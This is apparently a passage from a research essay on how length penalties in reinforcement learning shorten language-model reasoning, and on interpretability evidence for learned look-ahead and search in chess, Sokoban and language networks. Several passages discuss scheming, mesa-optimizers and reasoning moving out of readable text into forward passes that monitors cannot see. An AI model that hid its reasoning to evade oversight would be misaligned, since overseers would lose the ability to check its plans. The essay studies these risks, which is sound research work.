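times as high. On a hard problem that the short attempt solves 10% of the time, the longer one needs to succeed only a little over 11% of the time. If the short attempt succeeds 60% of the time, the longer one needs 66%. Once the short attempt succeeds more than 90% of the time, no longer attempt can be worthwhile. A penalty of this kind should therefore cut most from the easiest problems.

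In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) let the user request a length and subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for every token above or below it. The same penalty applied to every token would be much harsher. The 2,000 extra tokens in the example would have to raise the chance of success by 60 percentage points, whatever the difficulty. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* shrinks the reward slightly with each token, so the required improvement is again proportional to the existing chance of success.

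In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off every answer at a fixed number of tokens, so a model that hadn't finished by then scored 0.

Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, a report from the Chinese company Moonshot, compared several answers to the same problem. For each one they calculated

0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The reward for a correct answer includes this number. The reward for a wrong answer includes it only if it is negative, so long wrong answers are penalised but short ones gain nothing.

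Whether a reward penalises the length of failed attempts matters for the comparison with animals, because a mouse loses time and energy on a plan whether or not the plan works. Kimi's reward encourages a model to give up early on failed attempts, but Arora and Zanette's does not, because it scores every failed attempt 0 regardless of length. Only a length penalty on failures pushes models towards the human habit of giving up early on failed attempts. Such a penalty may also make training less stable. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites evidence that penalising length only in correct answers helps to prevent collapse, for reasons still unclear.

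The same example gives a rough check on slack. A 50-token passage that doesn't improve the answer would lower the reward for a correct answer of average length by 0.0025, not far from Carlsmith's 0.1%. If the model gets half its answers right, the reward varies so much by chance that training would need about 260,000 answers with the passage, and as many without, before the difference in average reward was as large as the typical random error. Arora and Zanette's training used 25,600 answers in total. But on problems that the model always solves, the reward varies only with length, and about 550 answers of each kind would be enough.

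So a small inefficiency may be invisible on hard problems and fairly visible on easy ones. A common training method makes this difference larger. It divides the rewards for each problem by their spread, and if every answer is correct, the spread comes entirely from the length penalty. Arora and Zanette show that if rewards are evenly spread between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer then gets a score of

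(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3

in which α has cancelled out. A mild penalty pushes as hard as a severe one. When they tried this, the answers quickly became shorter and accuracy fell sharply, so they left the division out. Roger's prediction concerns GRPO, a method that normally includes it, so a penalty that looks mild in the formula might not be mild in practice. His point about exploration would still apply.

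### How much shorter, and how much less accurate

Arora and Zanette trained two small models that had learned to reason by copying DeepSeek-R1. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, wrote much shorter answers after only 100 rounds of training. Hou and colleagues lowered their token limit from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 2,000. The table gives results on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and on AIME, a much harder American competition.

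| Model and penalty | Test | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, Arora and Zanette, α = 0.1 | MATH-500 | 4,000 → 2,800 | About 1% lower |
| The same model, α = 0.2 | AIME | 14,000 → 9,000 | About 2% lower |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Hou and colleagues | MATH-500 | 5,560 → 1,938 | 82.9% → 83.2% |
| The same model | AIME | 15,484 → 5,631 | 29.4% → 27.1% |
| QwQ-32B, Hou and colleagues | MATH-500 | 4,289 → 2,162 | 95.1% → 93.8% |
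| The same model | AIME | 13,822 → 7,631 | 78.8% → 72.5% |

AIME has only 30 questions, so even the largest drop in the table, 6.3 points, amounts to about two questions.

The length penalty reduced token use much more on easy problems than on hard ones, while the fixed token limit reduced it by similar proportions on both. Compared with the same training without a penalty, Arora and Zanette's models at α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on primary-school maths problems and 22% fewer on AIME, consistent with the worked example. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model wrote more than a page, and the retrained one answered within a few tokens. Under Hou and colleagues' token limit, the smaller model used 65% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and 64% fewer on AIME, and QwQ-32B used 50% and 45% fewer. Both models lost more accuracy on AIME than on MATH-500, because a fixed limit is the same for every problem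 and so removes tokens that were still useful on hard ones.

Training could shorten QwQ-32B's AIME answers from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy dropped steeply below that length. In Arora and Zanette's experiments, the highest length penalty (α = 0.4) also hurt accuracy disproportionately, which they attribute to answers shrinking faster than the model could adapt.

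Some of the lost accuracy may come from how researchers train the models rather than from the shorter answers themselves. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of cut-off with better training settings, and reduced answer length by more than 70% with higher accuracy than earlier methods.

In the Kimi report's larger-scale experiments, the short-answer model scored 60.8% on AIME with an average of 3,272 tokens. The long-reasoning model scored 77.5%, so at least some of the longer reasoning was useful.

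In L1, accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the length of the reasoning doubled, much like the returns to brute-force search in the toy model. A penalty on each token should therefore shorten reasoning without eliminating it, since the first few hundred tokens add far more accuracy than the last few thousand.

### What disappears from the reasoning

Shorter answers could contain less search, or just less repetition. To find out which, Hou and colleagues had GPT-4o label each part of a model's reasoning with one of nine activities, before and after training. The last column below is a rough estimate of how the number of steps in each activity changed, assuming the total fell by 65%, as the smaller model's token count did on MATH-500.

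| Activity | Share before | Share after | Estimated change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring alternative approaches | 10.9% | 3.7% | 88% fewer |
| Reassessing earlier reasoning | 15.2% | 8.7% | 80% fewer |
| Presenting the answer | 23.9% | 13.3% | 81% fewer |
| Computing or simplifying | 22.2% | 31.6% | 50% fewer |

Exploring alternatives, the closest of these activities to search, fell the most. Words that signal hesitation, such as "wait" and "hold on", also became much rarer per 1,000 tokens. Words that signal checking became only slightly rarer, and words associated with calculation became a little more common.

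Aggarwal and Welleck compared the words in L1's answers at 512 and 4,096 tokens. Words for checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in the long answers, which agrees with Hou and colleagues' finding that a tight budget reduces checking. The two studies disagree somewhat about exploration, because most words for it were relatively more frequent in L1's short answers. The exception was "Alternatively", probably the clearest sign of a second candidate, which became more frequent with length. The studies also differ in method, since L1 was trained to handle many budgets and Hou's models to meet a single limit.

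Reinforcement learning without a penalty on computation tends to lengthen reasoning. *Re²* (2026) reports that under an ordinary method, reasoning grew steadily longer because the model reflected, corrected itself and switched strategies more often. Many failed answers were long because the model kept trying to fix a flawed beginning. The paper's own method lets a model abandon an attempt and start again, which made it less likely to persist with a hopeless one, so penalizing tokens is not the only way to reduce unproductive persistence.

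Much of the reasoning that a penalty removes may have contributed little. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that as chains of reasoning get longer, a smaller share of their steps has much influence on the result. If a model writes out an alternative approach after it has already found the answer, GPT-4o classifies this as search, but removing it needn't affect the result.

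### Removed, shortened or replaced

A penalty on tokens could affect a model's search in three ways. The model might stop searching and answer from stored responses. It might search less, trying fewer candidates or checking them less often. Or it might write less and do more of the search within each forward pass, which doesn't add to the penalty.

The results are strong evidence that the penalties researchers have used do not completely remove written reasoning. Hou and colleagues' models still explored some alternatives. They also wrote 5,000 to 8,000 tokens on AIME, although an answer had to fit within 2,000 tokens to earn any reward in the last round of training. A model that had replaced its reasoning with stored responses would not need so many tokens. On 1 + 1, by contrast, training removed almost all of whatever the original model was doing over more than a page.

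Written reasoning can nearly disappear even when training doesn't penalize computation. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewarded models for assigning a high probability to a reference answer. On tasks whose answers a program can't check, the reasoning shrank to about 10 tokens and never recovered. The researchers suspect that the models initially predicted answers better with little reasoning because their earlier training had included none. Forcing the models to write more kept the reasoning long but worsened performance. This resembles the start-up requirement for search in the toy model.

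It also points to a limit of the other experiments, nearly all of which add a penalty on computation to a model that already reasons at length. They test whether the penalty removes an ability, not whether the ability would have appeared under it. Kimi Team and colleagues introduced their length penalty gradually because it slowed the early stages of training. This hints that a penalty matters more while a model is still learning to reason, as it would have for animals whose ancestors had faced one on every decision from the start.

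A penalty on tokens might also lead a model to replace written reasoning with hidden reasoning, and this is harder to rule out. Carlsmith suggested discouraging scheming by limiting a model's compute and by making it plan in readable text. A token penalty works against the second method because it penalizes readable planning more than hidden planning. Some developers replace written reasoning deliberately. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) had a model do part of its reasoning in internal states that it never turned into words. On a task of finding plot holes in stories, combining this with a length penalty gave both the shortest and the most accurate answers. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) adds a small controller that decides how long to keep refining the internal state, much like Graves's halting output.

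Ordinary models might also shift work from their written output into each forward pass without anyone intending it. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that a length penalty shortened the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model more than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The larger model might be doing more of the work inside each pass, but its original answers might also have contained more padding.

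Hou and colleagues checked whether the text became harder to read by using another model to measure its perplexity (how surprising a text is). The shortened reasoning was about as predictable as the original, with the smaller model's perplexity at 1.90 after shortening and 1.91 before. The models hadn't started writing in a dense private shorthand, but the check doesn't measure computation that never appears as text.

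Token counts, accuracy and labelled steps can therefore show whether a model has stopped writing out its reasoning or just writes less of it, but not whether the missing part was padding, search that the model has given up, or search that now happens inside the forward pass. One useful test would be to have the original and retrained models answer with no written reasoning. If the retrained model did better, training probably moved some of the work into the forward pass. New mazes of increasing length would make the test more informative, because accuracy should fall once the search needs more steps than one pass allows. But a better score on short mazes could also come from improved rules of thumb, so confirming hidden search would still require evidence from inside the network.

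## Looking inside trained networks for search

A standard network can't add layers when a problem is hard, so each forward pass has a fixed limit on computation. To find out whether networks learn to search within that limit, researchers have to examine what happens between input and output. Most have studied networks that play games, because it is fairly clear what a plan would look like in a game.

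A network looks ahead if it represents a likely future and uses it to decide what to do now. Search, which is easily confused with look-ahead, also requires predicting the results of several candidate actions and comparing them. A driver who brakes because there is always a queue around the next bend is looking ahead, but isn't comparing routes.

### Reading activity and changing it

Each layer of a running network produces a list of numbers called its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some fact from these numbers, such as the move a chess network will make two turns later. They usually also train a probe on a network with random weights for comparison, because a probe can sometimes learn to compute the answer from the activations even when the network hasn't.

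A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network's activations, but the network might not use it. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly. They can copy in activations from a run on a slightly different input (activation patching), set some activations to zero (ablation), or add a pattern that represents something like "push this box left" (steering).

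### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 15 layers and chooses a move in one forward pass, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not, so simple rules of thumb are less likely to explain its success. They counted each side's turn as a move, so the third move is the player's second.

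The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations of one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board. When they did this to the square where the piece would land on the third move, the average effect was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's own square, the next most influential square would have cut it only to 37%.

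One of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this weight to zero had an effect at least as large as lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18%. A probe on the trained network predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

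This is strong evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, did test this, using 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, A and B. Patching the square of the third move that would follow B often made the network more likely to play A, and vice versa. Any network of this kind compares moves in a weak sense, because its last step turns a score for every legal move into a probability. Cruz's result suggests that these scores rest partly on each move's predicted consequences, as the definition of search requires.

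The evidence covers only two branches at a time, in puzzles selected because the network's output did not clearly favor one move. Cruz also found signs of the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe for the seventh was weak. The attention weights that carry information back seem to respond to the same patterns of squares early and late in a sequence, so the network may be reusing one procedure at several depths. Cruz concedes that these results could still be sophisticated pattern matching.

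In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained another chess network to play without any outside search program, and its strength arguably approaches that of a grandmaster. Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles Leela's network in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead internally. The network is therefore not clear evidence that strong play doesn't need search, though people sometimes cite it that way.

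### When the last layers overrule the plan

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out, for each layer, which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped there. They then had these shortened versions play one another.

| Layers used | Rating |
|---|---|
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1,082 |
| 12 | 1,117 |
| 13 | 1,356 |
| 14 | 1,670 |
| 15 (the whole network) | 2,268 |

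The last three layers account for half of the full network's rating. The attention weight that carries information about the third move back to the first is in layer 13, where the rating begins to rise rapidly. But the table overstates how much limiting the number of layers would weaken a network, because one trained with only six layers would have learned to complete its computation by the sixth.

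In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move appeared in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, according to the tests that Jenner and colleagues used. Most of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to replace them with quieter, safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

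So one forward pass can contain both a computation that resembles search and stored preferences that override it. Someone who saw only the final move would conclude that the network had missed the sacrifice. The training target doesn't explain the error, because Leela's network learns to match the choices of a tree search, and that search favoured the correct move in 99.4% of these puzzles. A preference for safe moves probably helps in most of the games the network learned from.

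Chess is also a favourable case for finding search, because this network was trained to reproduce in a single pass the results of a much longer search.

### Growing routes in a box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used reinforcement learning to train a network to play Sokoban, without giving it a planning algorithm or a model of the game. The network runs three layers three times before each move, for nine layers of serial computation. It also keeps its memory from one move to the next. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels.

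Guez and colleagues then forced the trained network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Nothing on the board changed during those steps, but the network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simple stored policy would not benefit from the extra time. On the hardest levels, they compared a deeper version of the network with a program that ran an explicit tree search. The network solved 80% in less than 48 minutes, and the program solved 94% in 10 hours.

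In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes inside a network of the same design to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes between boxes and targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at once, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. The routes also became more accurate when the network had extra time.

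To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers built 200 levels in which a box could be pushed to its target by a short or a long route. They steered the network away from the short route and towards the first push of the long one. The network then solved the level by the long route in 56% to 81% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. Steering with random patterns succeeded in 4% to 32% of cases.

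Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They could predict more than 90% of its box movements 50 steps ahead, but concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search. They found no sign that it gave each competing plan a value, and extra thinking time didn't help more on levels where a standard search program had to examine more positions.

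A year later, some of the same researchers found a mechanism for choosing between routes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the weights build a route:

1. The network marks possible first pushes next to the boxes and last pushes next to the targets.
2. Its weights extend each route square by square, in line with how a push moves a box.
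3. If a route meets an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route form.
4. Where two routes would push the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

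This is the clearest case of learned search discussed here. The routes are candidates, the weights predict where each push leads, and the suppression selects one route. The comparison is crude, since the route that connects a box to a target first tends to win. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

The paper describes the network as a mesa-optimizer. The strengths of the network's routes act as its own measure of value, which differs slightly from the training reward because that reward subtracts points for every step. The evidence for search seems stronger to me than the evidence for a separate objective, since the preference for whichever route connects first might just be a side effect of how routes grow.

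The network's design also makes this kind of search easy to learn. Its memory is laid out like the board, and each square's values depend mostly on its neighbours, so a few small sets of weights can extend a route anywhere on the board. In the toy model's terms, the base optimizer needs few bits for each bit of search. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

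### Walking in circles to think

Besides working under a limit, the Sokoban network in the 2024 experiments lost 0.1 reward for every step and gained 10 for finishing a level. The network had no option to stand still, but it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level.

The network's plan improved about 60% faster while it was walking in circles than during other steps at the same stage of a level. Giving the network six extra steps to compute before its first move eliminated about three-quarters of the circles it walked early in a level. Both results suggest that the network walks in circles to gain time for computation.

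Six steps of pacing subtract 0.6 from the reward, so they pay for themselves if they raise the chance of finishing the level by

0.6 / 10 = 6 percentage points

or somewhat less, because a network that gets stuck keeps losing 0.1 a step until time runs out. Six free steps raised the success rate by 4.7% on average, with larger gains on harder levels. It is therefore plausible that pacing pays on the levels where the network does it.

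The researchers also trained versions that could stand still, with penalties for doing so ranging from 0.05 to 0.1. When the penalty was lower, the networks replaced more of their pacing with standing still, but the total time they spent on the two barely changed. Unlike most language models trained with length penalties, these networks were penalized for time from the start of training, and they still learned to take extra time to compute. But the penalties for standing still differed only by a factor of two, and the penalty for moving was always 0.1, so the experiment doesn't show how large a penalty would stop them from doing so.

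### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known example from a language model is a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku whose first line ends with "grab it" and whose second ends with "rabbit". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the model planned the rhyme in advance, although Anthropic had first guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, six tokens before the model wrote the rhyme.

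According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the pattern for words that rhyme with "it". Suppressing "habit" also changed words in the middle of the line, so the early choice of rhyme influenced the wording that led up to it.

These results show look-ahead, but they are weak evidence of search. The model had two candidate words and favoured one, but the results don't show that it predicted how the line would turn out with each and compared them. It could have retrieved words that rhyme with "it" and go with carrots, then used the strongest.

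Results for other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence, across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, that models choose a rhyme early and then choose words that lead up to it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen-3 models chose a rhyme early but did little to prepare for it in the preceding words. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that changing the activity at the line break did not affect the rhyme in the small open models it tested.

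Some of the disagreement may come from relying on probes. The first line already ends with the sound that the second has to match, so a probe at the line break could be detecting a memory of that sound rather than a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found rhyme information at the line break in many models, more clearly in larger ones, but interventions showed that only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 used it.

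### Graphs that outgrow the network

A graph is a set of points joined by lines, like the junctions and passages of a maze. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the task of determining which points in a graph are connected. With suitable training examples, the networks learned to search in parallel. For every point, they kept a set of the points reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets into larger ones, so the number of points the networks could cover grew exponentially with the number of layers.

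The networks had more difficulty learning to search as the graphs grew. Adding parameters didn't solve the problem, and neither did letting the networks write out the search step by step.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, give a possible reason. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle any graph in which the shortest route between two connected points is never longer than

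3<sup>L</sup>

steps. Three layers are enough for routes of 27 steps and four for routes of 81, so four would cover the 40-junction route through the maze. A network that could extend a route by only one step per layer would need 40.

Whether a network learns this method depends on its training examples. Graphs within the limit push the weights towards the exact method, while graphs beyond it push them towards a rule of thumb based on how many lines meet at each point. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs within the limit, standard transformers learned the exact method too. The larger graphs in the earlier study may have caused trouble for the same reason, but nobody has shown this.

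The shape of the graph also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that transformers do well on grids with few dimensions, which most resemble a maze or a Sokoban board, and struggle with graphs made of many separate chains. Increasing network size helped more on grids than on chains. All these experiments trained networks on one artificial task, so their failures are weak evidence about what the largest current models can do.

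### Answers without written reasoning

Researchers can measure what a large model can do without written reasoning by making it answer immediately. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* used this method to test Claude Opus 4.5, since overtaken by newer models, on fairly easy competition maths problems. The model got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt also contained filler, such as a string of numbers to count through. Models released before 2024 had shown no benefit from filler.

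Filler tokens add no information about the problem and don't increase serial depth. The model most likely uses them as working space to do more work in parallel. This shows that the compute available before an answer can grow without any written reasoning, but the model isn't necessarily searching. It may solve the problems by direct calculation, as the archerfish seems to do.

The limit may also rise as architectures change. Sheffield and colleagues want AI companies to disclose how far their architectures allow reasoning that never appears as text.

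### Ceilings and prices

Leela's network and the graph networks had a limit on computation but no penalty for using it, so training did not favour using less. With such a limit, the successful networks do much of their computation in parallel. The Sokoban network extends many routes at once, and the graph networks triple their reach with each layer. The limit therefore favours parallel search over long serial chains, much as a predator does by limiting the time an animal has to respond.

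The results of Ye and colleagues also suggest that a limit, unlike a simple deadline, can affect searches that fit within it. If too many training problems exceed the limit, a network may learn a rule of thumb and apply it even to problems it could have solved by search.

Of these studies, only the Sokoban experiments with pacing bear directly on the effect of penalizing computation. Researchers could extend them by training networks under a much wider range of step penalties, from zero to several times the present one, and then checking each network for the weights that extend and compare routes. If those weights disappeared as the penalty rose, while the networks still solved easy levels, that would be direct evidence that penalizing computation can lead networks to use stored responses instead of search.
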